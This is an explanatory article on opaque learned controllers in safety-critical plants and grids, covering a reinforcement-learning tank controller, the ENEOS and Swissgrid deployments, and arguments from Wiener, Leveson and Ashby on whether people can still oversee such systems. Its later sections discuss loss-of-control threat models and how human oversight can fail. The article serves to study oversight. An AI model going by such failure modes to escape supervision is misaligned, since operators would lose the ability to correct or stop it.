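# Black-Box AI in Safety-Critical Control: Can People Still Understand and Oversee It?

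## What is a black-box controller, and what does overseeing one mean?

Control engineering keeps physical processes where people want them, such as a car at its set speed, a chemical reactor at its temperature, or a power grid at its frequency. The controller is the part of the system that uses measurements to set what the valves, motors, brakes or switches do next. For most of the field's history, an engineer wrote down the controller's rule, and another engineer could read it. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, which usually adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network. Such a controller is opaque, or a black box, when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Learned controllers have started to appear in physical infrastructure, and some researchers fear that their wide adoption would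 leave people unable in practice to oversee that infrastructure.

### One tank, three controllers

A pump refills a tank of water that drains through a hole in its floor, and the goal is to hold the level at 6 centimetres. Engineers call the process being controlled, here the tank, the plant. A sensor measures the water level. The controller compares that measurement with the target and computes a voltage, which the pump (the actuator) turns into flow. The sensor then measures the new level, and the loop repeats. A University of Illinois lecture on feedback control uses the term control law for the rule that maps sensor signals to actuator signals. Machine learning researchers call this rule a policy.

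Closing the loop corrects for problems nobody foresaw, such as a partly clogged hole or a worn pump. But feedback can make a system unstable if it is used badly, and it carries noise from the sensors into the plant, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion to a control textbook.

By far the most common control law is the PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. If e is the error, meaning the target minus the measured level, the controller's output u is

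u = kp · e + ki · ∫e dt + kd · de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small error that persists produces a growing correction. The derivative term extends the error's current trend a short way ahead, which damps oscillation. An engineer tunes the rule by choosing the three gains kp, ki and kd. In a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID feedback (cited in Åström and Murray, *Feedback Systems*, 2020).

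An engineer with a model of the tank can predict how such a rule will behave before anyone switches on the pump. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren, 2023) uses a laboratory version with two identical tanks, one draining into the other, where the controller must hold the level in the lower tank. Its simulations include a roughly tuned rule with only a proportional term, which gives the pump 5 volts plus 2 volts for every centimetre by which the level falls short of the target. From these two numbers and the measured dimensions of the tanks, an engineer can work out in a few lines of algebra that for a target of 6 centimetres the level will settle near 7.5, because 5 volts is far more than the pump needs. Doubling the gain would roughly halve the error, and adding an integral term would remove it.

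Model predictive control replaces the fixed formula with a calculation. The engineer supplies a mathematical model of the plant, an objective to minimise (for example, the squared distance from the target) and constraints, such as keeping the pump voltage between 0 and 10 and the level below the rim. At every time step, a computer simulates the tank some way ahead and searches for the sequence of voltages that minimises the objective without breaking any constraint. It applies only the first voltage, then takes a new measurement and repeats the process.

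A model predictive controller has no short formula to read, but much of it is still readable. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variables of a physical model have a meaning, so a limit on one of them, such as a vehicle's top speed, can be written directly as a constraint. An engineer can check or change that constraint and print out the predicted level for the next few minutes. Sometimes no sequence of voltages satisfies all the constraints and the solver returns nothing, so designers often replace hard limits with heavy penalties. If the engineer replaces the physical model with a neural network, the predicted variables may lose their meaning, which makes the controller much harder to read.

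Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Zhang and colleagues set the reward to the negative of the distance between the water level and the target. A training algorithm varied the pump voltage, recorded the results and used them to adjust a neural network. The network takes the two water levels and the target as inputs and outputs a voltage. It has three layers of 128 units and about 33,700 adjustable numbers, compared with two in the proportional rule. An engineer can print them all, but no single number represents the size of the hole, the strength of the pump or the height of the rim. If the rim is lowered, there is no line the engineer can edit to account for the change.

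After 5,000 training samples on the real tank, the network ran the pump at full power whatever the target. The tank was then so full that small random changes in voltage no longer moved the level, so new data carried almost no information, and the controller still failed after 15,000 samples. A second network, which only added corrections to the simple proportional rule, learned to follow the targets and did better than the rule alone. Zhang and colleagues stress that an ordinary PID controller handles this tank well; they were studying the weakness of the learning method. The first network's failure also showed that a fault in an opaque controller can be obvious to anyone watching the pump, even though nobody would find it by reading the weights.

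A network this small is only partly a black box. It has three inputs, so if each can take a hundred values, a laptop can compute the output for all million combinations and an engineer can plot the results. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A controller that steers by camera takes in thousands of pixels, which have far too many combinations to plot.

Engineers accept the loss of readability partly because good models are not always available. In the comparisons that Reiter and colleagues collected, predictive control mostly did better where the model was known, by less than 4% in two studies and by 16% in another. Reinforcement learning did better in real-world drone racing. It also did better in some cases with poor models, though the researchers in those cases had not tried predictive controllers built to withstand model error. Another advantage of a trained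 network is that it computes its answer in a short, bounded time, which often cannot be guaranteed for a solver working on a nonlinear problem.

### What makes a system safety-critical

This matters little when the loop controls a tank of rinse water, but it matters when the same loop controls a vessel of flammable solvent. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. The definition covers flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, power grids and chemical plants. The report excludes purely digital systems such as chatbots, though it acknowledges that they can also cause harm.

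The National Academies committee treats risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. That level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service. A controller can therefore be called safe only for a stated use under stated conditions.

### Where opacity comes from

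People call systems opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third is machine learning itself. A learned model with very many inputs and internal numbers reaches its results in a way that does not match the steps of human reasoning, so it stays opaque even to a specialist with full access.

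Disclosure removes only secrecy. A vendor can give the regulator its source code, its training data and all its weights, and the regulator may still have nobody who can read them. Hiring and training staff would fix that, at a cost, but neither disclosure nor expertise helps with the scale of the model. For example, Zhang and colleagues openly describe the tank controller's architecture, reward and training settings, and a control engineer has the expertise to follow them. That engineer still could not tell from the list of 33,700 numbers why the pump gets 4 volts and not 5.

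Disclosure is still useful, and the National Academies committee recommends publishing models, training data and test methods so that users can judge the risks. But the committee also observes that the largest models are so big that it has so far been virtually impossible to explain their outputs or trace them to a cause. Disclosure also cannot supply a written specification where none exists. A conventional component comes with one, so an inspector can compare what the component does with what it should do. For a learned component, the committee explains, the specification is the set of training examples, so there may be no document that states how the controller should behave in a situation the examples left out. Safety standards nevertheless require components to be interpretable and traceable.

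### What it means to understand a controller

Arguments about black boxes often go wrong because "understanding" can mean at least three things. A person may know how the controller gets from measurements to actions. They may be able to predict what it will do in a given situation. Or they may have a guarantee about limits, for instance that the level in a tank will never pass the rim. In a simple system these often go together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a person can have one without another.

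The steam engine governor, a spinning device that regulates engine speed, is an early example of a controller whose whole mechanism people could see before they could predict its behavior. James Watt patented his governor in 1788, and by 1868 England had more than 75,000 of them. James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of when a governor holds its speed steady only that year, according to the University of Illinois lecture, and he could solve only the simpler cases. The general criterion followed in 1876.

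PID rules can surprise people too. Åström and Murray simulate a cruise control on a car that meets a hill so steep that the car slows even with the throttle fully open, while the integral term keeps adding up the error. Twenty seconds later the car is back at its set speed, but the accumulated error keeps the throttle fully open, so the car overshoots and takes another fifteen seconds to settle. Engineers call this windup and have standard fixes for it, but someone who had only read the formula could easily miss the effect.

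People can often predict what a machine will do without knowing how it works. Most drivers know fairly well how their car will brake but could not explain an anti-lock system. Their knowledge comes from experience, so it is reliable only in roughly the conditions they have experienced. This limits how well people can predict learned controllers. Reiter and colleagues write that, outside their training conditions, reinforcement learning policies can generalise to some extent, but with "hardly any predictable behavior".

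A guarantee can hold without either. A wide enough overflow pipe keeps the level below the tank's rim whether the controller is a formula, a network or a person. But guarantees are narrow and depend on conditions. Åström and Murray prove that integral action leaves no lasting error if the loop settles. Suppose it has settled, with the voltage constant and the level still a centimetre low. The sum of errors would keep growing and the voltage with it, which contradicts the assumption that the voltage is constant. The proof holds for nonlinear plants, but it doesn't establish that the loop will settle. The guarantees of predictive control hold relative to a particular model of the plant and its uncertainty. If the real tank differs from the model by more than the designer allowed for, the guarantee no longer applies.

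Much of the disagreement over opaque controllers is about which of these a safety argument needs. Those who consider understanding indispensable usually mean understanding the mechanism. Those who consider tested and bounded behaviour sufficient rely on prediction and guarantees. They can fairly reply that Watt's customers could see the mechanism of their engines but could not tell from that alone when the engines would run steadily.

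### Oversight and control

Oversight means watching a system and judging its behaviour, with the power to have it corrected or stopped. Regulations often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that the two should be kept separate. In the paper, control covers measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as programmed limits, interlocks, or a person who must approve an action. Oversight covers detecting failures, repairing them, and the incentives that make the next one less likely. It belongs to management and governance, or comes after the event, or both. An overseer needs some control over the system to prevent harm and not only record it.

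People can take part in a running system in two easily confused ways. With a human in the loop, the system proposes each action and a person approves it before it is carried out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Zhang and colleagues' tank controller issues a new voltage every two seconds, so a human in the loop would face 1,800 approvals an hour. It is hard to imagine anyone examining them. Manheim and Homewood call such arrangements a "veneer" of oversight, where the person's role is a formality and the design leaves no room for independent judgement.

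On-the-loop supervision suits fast equipment better, and ordinary controllers have long allowed for it. The PID design in Åström and Murray's textbook includes a switch between automatic and manual control. While the operator drives the pump by hand, the integral term follows the operator's setting, so that returning to automatic does not jolt the plant. For the switch to be useful, the supervisor must understand the system and its outputs and be able to act before harm is done, two conditions that Manheim and Homewood set out. Fuel injection in a car engine, for example, fails the second condition because it runs too fast for anyone to supervise live, so engineers set its limits in advance.

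For the first condition, Manheim and Homewood list what there is to understand: the system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. They add that the details vary greatly from system to system. Every form of oversight requires the ability to detect a failure. This is easy with the tank, because a gauge shows the level and everybody knows the target. It is much harder when the consequences of an action appear late, or when a good action and a bad one look the same from the control room. In those cases, the supervisor has to know what the controller should have done.

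## Where do learned systems already control physical infrastructure?

Outside driverless cars, learned systems seldom directly control equipment whose failure can hurt people. Most AI in the control rooms of grids, railways and plants forecasts demand, sorts alarms or proposes plans, and a person decides what to do. The exceptions matter more for oversight because the model's output adjusts valves or power reserves without anyone approving it. One such system has run part of a Japanese chemical plant since 2022.

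### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi. A distillation column there separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons with nearly the same boiling point. Swings in the column's liquid level can spoil the product. Waste heat and steam both heat the column, but steam takes fuel and money to produce, so the company wants to use as much waste heat as it can without upsetting the level.

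Two valves control this balance. The company had tried to automate them with its ordinary control system and with advanced process control, a family of methods that includes model predictive control. Both attempts failed because of changes in the weather and other disturbances, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

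In August 2020 the plant began a joint trial with Yokogawa, an automation company that had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy there instead of letting the algorithm experiment on the real column. Engineers then compared the policy's actions with plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

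For the next six months, the policy only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system, the network of computers that runs the plant. They had time to do this because the column responded slowly.

On 17 January 2022 the team let the policy set the valves itself. It ran for 35 days, until 21 February, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could stop it themselves, but evidently some of them wanted permission first. The staff also say that operators are now comfortable with the system and that people can learn from its unfamiliar moves.

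The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in ENEOS Materials' production technology department, told a Yokogawa customer conference in 2026 that the system had been in routine use for more than four years and that the model had caused no problems.

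These figures all come from the operator and its vendor, Yokogawa, which sponsored the Control Global article and published the other accounts itself. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the baseline for the steam figure is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving does not apply to the whole plant. The comparison is also with people turning valves, so it does not show whether a better predictive controller would have done as well.

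The four-year record covers a system that people kept revising, as is normal in engineering, rather than one unchanged policy. The 2023 announcement lists as a strength that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. But Yokogawa's later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run, and mentions work on another.

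"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Rule-based limits restrict the model's settings, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop an unsafe action) remain active. Operators can also switch the AI off and return to conventional control. None of the accounts gives the number of times a limit or an interlock had to correct the model, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the good record is due to the model and how much to the equipment around it.

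### Control rooms for power, trains and aircraft

In Switzerland, an AI tool directly controls part of the work of balancing the power grid. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to keep the frequency of the European grid at 50 hertz. When they drift apart, Swissgrid, which operates the country's high-voltage network, activates control energy, paying for extra or reduced generation at short notice. A tool called the Optimizer Autopilot has done this automatically since 2025, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* on the company's website. It predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators regularly check the results.

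At first, the Optimizer only made recommendations, and operators hardly used it. They had activated control energy for decades and saw no reason why a machine should do it better, and the tool took up too much of their time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, then turned the tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. The manual phase at Yokkaichi gave people time to gain confidence in the model, but at Swissgrid the manual step had become an obstacle. Removing that obstacle is a reason to automate that has little to do with whether anyone understands the system better.

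It is hard to say how opaque the autopilot is because Steiner calls it AI but does not name the kind of model. Choosing the cheapest suitable offers requires no learning, so the forecast may be the only learned part.

Other grid decisions remain with people. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025) describes current practice in three sectors. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues wrote it with staff of the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the railways Deutsche Bahn and SBB, and the Portuguese air traffic service NAV Portugal. When a power line is about to overload, grid engineers look for a remedy themselves. They can reroute power by changing connections, shift generation between plants, use batteries or limit consumption. They test each idea in a simulator and have few tools that suggest remedies.

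Operators have limited time to search for a remedy. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line must be relieved by 14:30 and the remedy takes 20 minutes, the operator has until 14:10 to decide. After the deadline, the heated line may expand so far that automatic protection disconnects it, which shifts its load onto other lines. An assistant that suggested good remedies early would give operators more time to examine them, which is the use the grid companies propose in the paper.

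TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, already has a tool called GridOptions that looks up to 24 hours ahead and shows operators a range of switching strategies, with the evidence for and against each. The operator chooses one and arranges the switching, so the software never operates a breaker itself. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which eight senior operators used GridOptions to work through a set of tasks. None failed, though four asked for help at some point. Their average trust score was 69 out of 100. The tool never gave poor advice during the trial, so the results show that operators can use GridOptions but not whether they would notice its errors.

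GridOptions also shows how loosely people use the word AI. It runs an optimisation that searches for strategies that are both good and different from one another, and it need not contain a trained policy. Viebahn and colleagues count it among the first AI-based tools in any transmission control room and describe the field as "still in its infancy". A benchmarking report by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found a handful of grid operators at an early stage of using machine learning to reconfigure the network. It also found that no product could yet handle limits on heat, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale.

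Balancing was automated first, probably because the decision is narrower. The autopilot needs an amount of energy and a set of offers. Managing congestion involves a huge number of possible combinations, several control rooms, and effects that may spread to distant parts of the grid. Mussi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning still struggles with networks of that size.

When a late train disrupts a dense timetable, railway dispatchers change speeds, routes or platforms, sometimes within minutes, and each change can delay other trains. According to Mussi and colleagues, railways are exploring several degrees of automation. In the most automated version, software would detect a conflict, choose a remedy and carry it out, while supervisors reviewed its performance and adjusted settings such as which trains have priority. In a more cooperative version, dispatchers and software would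 check each other's proposals.

In air traffic management, the paper looks at how airspace is divided into sectors, each handled by a team of controllers. Supervisors decide when to split a busy sector or merge two quiet ones, without an integrated decision tool. The proposed AI system would forecast when a change is needed and either recommend a new division or implement it. The system would help manage controllers' workload, but it would not put a learned policy in charge of keeping individual aircraft apart.

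Mussi and colleagues want humans to keep supervising final decisions in all three sectors and to be able to return to manual control. They concede that how far such oversight is feasible remains an open question.

### Language models as assistants

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have reached the control room as tools for searching and summarising information. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation that works for utilities, presented several prototypes in March 2026. Its alarm assistant, aLLarMa, lets an operator ask in plain English which alarms concern voltage, or which ones keep switching on and off. It answers with a table, a diagram and an explanation. According to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the design keeps the operational data separate from the language model and has guardrails that "eliminate hallucinations"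 (made-up content). The slides include no test results to support this claim, and the public demonstration covers a single substation.

The latest version also suggests basic actions, which expands its role even though the software changes little. An operator can check a summary of alarms against the alarm list, but has no similar list for checking a suggested action.

A second EPRI prototype, Raphson, helps engineers plan the grid. An engineer sets an objective and approves a scope of work, and then a group of AI agents runs simulations and writes a report. One agent specialises in protection relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Its listed tasks include checking that relays act in the right order and updating their settings. The agent would not operate relays in real time, but if an engineer approved a wrong setting from its report, the relay would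 later apply that setting faster than anyone could step in. An advisory system can therefore still cause harm if no one notices its error.

Vendors are moving in the same direction. *Enline* (2026), a case description from the European electricity industry association Eurelectric, presents an AI agent that starts studies in a control room's analysis programs and briefs the operator on the results.

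At nuclear plants, the first uses of language models have been further from the controls. In November 2024, the Californian utility PG&E announced that staff at its Diablo Canyon plant would use a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search the plant's many technical documents. The tool finds and summarises text and has no part in running the reactors.

### Cooling plants, fusion experiments and fighter aircraft

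Data centres moved from advice to direct control earlier than the grid did. Google's cooling system at first only recommended actions, which operators found too laborious to carry out. In August 2018, Google and its sister company DeepMind announced a version that acted on its own. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It chose the best combination that met its safety constraints, and the local control system checked those actions again before carrying them out. The companies reported average savings of about 30%. Operators could leave AI mode at any time and return to ordinary rule-based control. The case resembles Yokkaichi more in method than in danger, because a cooling failure mainly threatens equipment and service.

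In fusion research, control decisions come too fast for a person to approve each one. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold very hot gas, called plasma, in place. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained in simulation had controlled the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed over to the network at a set time. The experiments were short and took place on a research machine, not in a power station.

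Learned agents also flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock combat against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The US defence research agency DARPA disclosed the tests in April 2024. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. The tests provide little evidence about learned control in civil aviation, such as on airliners in daily service, because the X-62A is an experimental aircraft and had trained pilots ready to take over.

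### Who keeps track of these systems?

On 17 September 2026, New York State's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI systems within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures for using them. The commission asked for this information before judging any utility's practice, so the order is better described as the start of an inquiry than as an audit, the term used in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). The utilities must also state what kind of model they use and report twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026).

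The commission fears that errors, bias, cyberattacks and a lack of transparency could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* mentions predicting outages, serving customers, finding failing equipment and analyzing drone images to spot trees near power lines, none of which controls grid equipment directly. The commission's definition of an AI system covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the inventories will separate advice from control only if utilities describe how they use each output.

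Utilities may also lack adequate records of individual AI decisions. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities "could not reconstruct" what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, though this is one person's judgement, not a survey result. An article in Utility Dive makes the same complaint about security software. In its invented but plausible example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool passes on 500. The article says most utilities could not later show an auditor why it was right to ignore the other 9,500.

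Better logs would solve part of the auditing problem, since a utility can record the inputs and outputs of even an opaque model. But logs won't show why the model produced an output, which is harder to determine. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use, so at least some utilities treat this gap as a reason to wait.

The table compares systems that act with systems that advise. The Google entry describes the arrangement reported in 2018, and the X-62A entry describes the one reported in 2024.

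| System | What it controls | Who can override it | What takes over if it is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials column | Two valves on a butadiene distillation column | Operators; limits and interlocks also constrain it | Conventional plant control, with the two valves back in operators' hands |
| Swissgrid Optimizer Autopilot | Activation of control energy | Operators monitor it; Steiner describes no override procedure | Steiner names no fallback; operators did the task before 2025 |
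| TenneT GridOptions | Nothing directly; it recommends switching strategies | Operators, who take every decision | Operators' own analysis and simulations |
| EPRI aLLarMa (prototype) | Nothing directly; it explains alarms and suggests basic actions | Operators, who decide whether to act | The ordinary alarm list |
| Google data-centre cooling | Cooling equipment | Operators; the local control system also checks each action | Ordinary on-site control rules |
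| X-62A test aircraft | The aircraft's flight in mock combat | Safety pilots on board | The safety pilots |

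## Why might opaque control outrun human understanding?

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described this problem long before neural networks ran chemical plants. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) allowed that people can perhaps understand any machine they build sooner or later, but he worried about the delay. A machine that works much faster than people may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism comes too late to matter. He concluded that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance to prevent disasters.

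Wiener's main example was a checkers program from IBM. It scored moves by weighing factors such as the pieces' value and freedom to move, and it revised the weights by going back over earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors, so the program was far easier to read than the tank controller's 33,700 numbers. Wiener still thought it had escaped the programmer's full control, because the programmer could not foresee its tactics or the weights it would settle on.

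Wiener also distinguished the power to act from the knowledge of when to act. A paralysed person cannot move, whereas a person with ataxia may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they get no feedback about where their limbs are. An operator who has a working off switch but cannot tell when to use it is like the person with ataxia. This problem can arise even with a slow machine. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

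Wiener left one option for people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, which is to make quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. Engineers who rely on tests and built-in limits instead of live supervision take this approach, so both sides of the present dispute can find support in his paper.

### The argument in five premises

Applied to learned controllers, the argument has five premises:

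1. Operators will adopt learned controllers widely in equipment that can hurt people.
2. These controllers are opaque because of their scale, and not only because vendors keep them secret.
3. To oversee a system, a person needs a working model of it, meaning a good enough idea of what it is doing and what it will do next.
4. People have limited time and attention, while controllers can act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow.
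5. Once an operation depends on learned controllers, withdrawing them is costly.

If all five premises hold, people will keep the formal right to stop these systems but will often not know when they should, or will find the consequences of stopping them unacceptable. Most authors defend only some of the premises.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published on 3 December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the most recent case for the claims about adoption and dependence. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is becoming essential to running US energy, transport and communications networks, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. They cite the 1990s as a precedent,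 when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with. They want remedies now, before changes become too expensive.

"Essential" overstates the role of AI in control rooms today, where most of it is still used to forecast, sort or propose actions. The word is more plausible as a prediction. Swissgrid and Google both moved from advice to automatic action because the manual step was a burden, and other operators will face the same pressure. Pendleton and colleagues are also concerned with resilience in general, including the concentration of AI in a handful of companies, and readable models would leave much of that concern unaddressed.

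In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) start from Burrell's account of opacity and argue that a model can be too large for even an expert to understand. They add that retraining makes this worse, because a new version can replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. They exempt small models, which can be transparent, so their claim applies only to networks above a certain size.

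The premise about working models has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, which Liu and Xu (2025) hold in *Human-controllable AI*, meaningful control requires people to understand how an AI system makes its decisions. In the weak form, people only need to know what the system is likely to do and when that would be dangerous.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, support the claims about attention and dependence. They argue that when an AI system acts much faster than the person in charge of it, that person cannot react in time and has to rely on predictions, which may be poor for a complex system. They also describe people who leave a system running even though they can see it should be taken offline. People may do this to avoid losing revenue or disrupting a service, because investors are pressuring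 them, or because they are reluctant to admit that an expensive project has gone wrong.

Operators at Yokkaichi seem only mildly dependent on the system so far, since they can still resume control of the two valves. But how well they could do so depends on how practiced they are at adjusting the valves, and the system has now done that job for more than four years.

The word "outrun" suggests a race between two quantities. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the distance between them as

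G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They add that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. The existing safeguards may have margin to spare. A constant gap may also be unsafe already.

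### What does a supervisor need to know?

Accident research gives the best support for the premise about working models. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part has broken. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she lists four conditions for controlling a process. The controller, which may be a person or a machine, must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to observe its state, and have a model of it. The model includes the current state, the relationships between the variables, and how the process can change. A thermostat may need a model with only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large model.

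A controller whose model is wrong can follow its own rules perfectly and still give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give the right one at the wrong time, or stop one too soon or too late. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, interpreted sensor noise as touchdown and shut off the engines during the descent. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring with the doors to the car deck open, believing they were shut.

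Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives a fuller example, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and part of the procedure was to warm the reactor with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites.

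This time the two reacted and produced gas. When liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit, an automatic device closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. The operators saw alarms and swings in pressure, but they expected both during a restart. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. The reactor burst even though the protective equipment had worked as designed.

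The Moerdijk explosion is good evidence that supervisors with a wrong model of the process make dangerous decisions. It is weaker evidence about opaque controllers, because it involved no learned controller and the missing knowledge concerned the chemistry. Reading the control rules would not have revealed that the catalyst had changed. Leveson predicts that AI will make such problems worse, since people who monitor automation already face harder problems than people who follow a fixed procedure. The paper includes no accident involving AI to support this prediction.

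A learned controller gives the supervisor more to model, because the person now oversees both the plant and the controller. An accurate picture of the plant alone may not be enough. Barrett and colleagues list ways a supervisor can misunderstand the AI. The supervisor may overestimate what the system can handle, fail to notice that conditions have moved away from those of its training, or miss a change in its behaviour after an update. They tried the list on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI to monitor chats for bomb threats. Safety engineers at a plant can use the list to decide what to look for, but it does not show how often any of these errors occurs.

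According to *Engineering a Safer World*, no model is complete, and a supervisor's model need only be complete enough that using it violates no safety constraint. To prevent a flood, the tank's supervisor needs to know that the level is near the rim, that it is rising, and that switching off the pump will stop it. Knowing the network's weights would not help. The standard is harder to meet when an action does its damage hours later, or when the right response depends on what the controller will do next. The supervisor then has to predict what the controller will do, and outside familiar conditions, understanding its mechanism may be the only reliable way to do that. Accident research therefore supports the weak form of the premise in general, but the strong form only in some plants.

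### What Ashby's results prove

Some authors give the premise a mathematical basis in the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different states something can take. Suppose a regulator faces D different disturbances and has R different responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

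A supervisor who faces twelve kinds of fault with three possible responses will see at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one fault, so the supervisor can correctly handle at most three of the twelve. Better judgement does not raise this limit, because the supervisor has too few responses.

The law relies heavily on the assumption that different faults need different responses. That assumption fails when an emergency stop works for every fault. Cutting power to the pump, for example, stops the tank from filling no matter which of the twelve faults is present. A power grid in the middle of a disturbance has no equivalent, because disconnecting one line shifts its load onto others. Supervisors therefore need much less variety when a plant has a safe state they can reach from any condition.

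Ashby also showed that a regulator can do no better than its information allows. A person with a hundred buttons and one warning light can usefully do only two things, one when the light is on and one when it is off. This result puts Wiener's point about ataxia in mathematical form, and it implies that the limits of human attention also limit people's ability to control a system.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) list four requirements for being in control: requisite variety; the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; and subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal. They count too little reaction time as a lack of variety and conclude that people can lose some control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. But they define control as reliably achieving one's goals, which does not require direct control over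 the AI. By this definition, a town that reliably gets clean water is in control of its supply even if nobody understands the network that sets the pumps.

A later theorem appears to go further. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They measured success by how little the outcomes vary. A regulator that does not always respond to the same state of the system in the same way can be made either more successful or simpler. If its responses lead to different outcomes, always choosing the one whose outcome is already more common would reduce the variation. If they lead to the same outcome, switching between them is needless complication. The best and simplest regulator therefore has exactly one response for each state.

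Conant and Ashby call this matching of responses to states a model, but they mean much less by it than the word suggests. A table that lists one pump voltage for each water level would qualify, though it would not explain why the tank drains. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* calls the result fairly simple and worth knowing, but says the original paper makes misleading claims and does not state clearly what it shows. John Wentworth's post *Fixing the good regulator theorem* quotes a similar complaint, which says that the mathematician John Baez doubted the paper proves what it sets out to prove.

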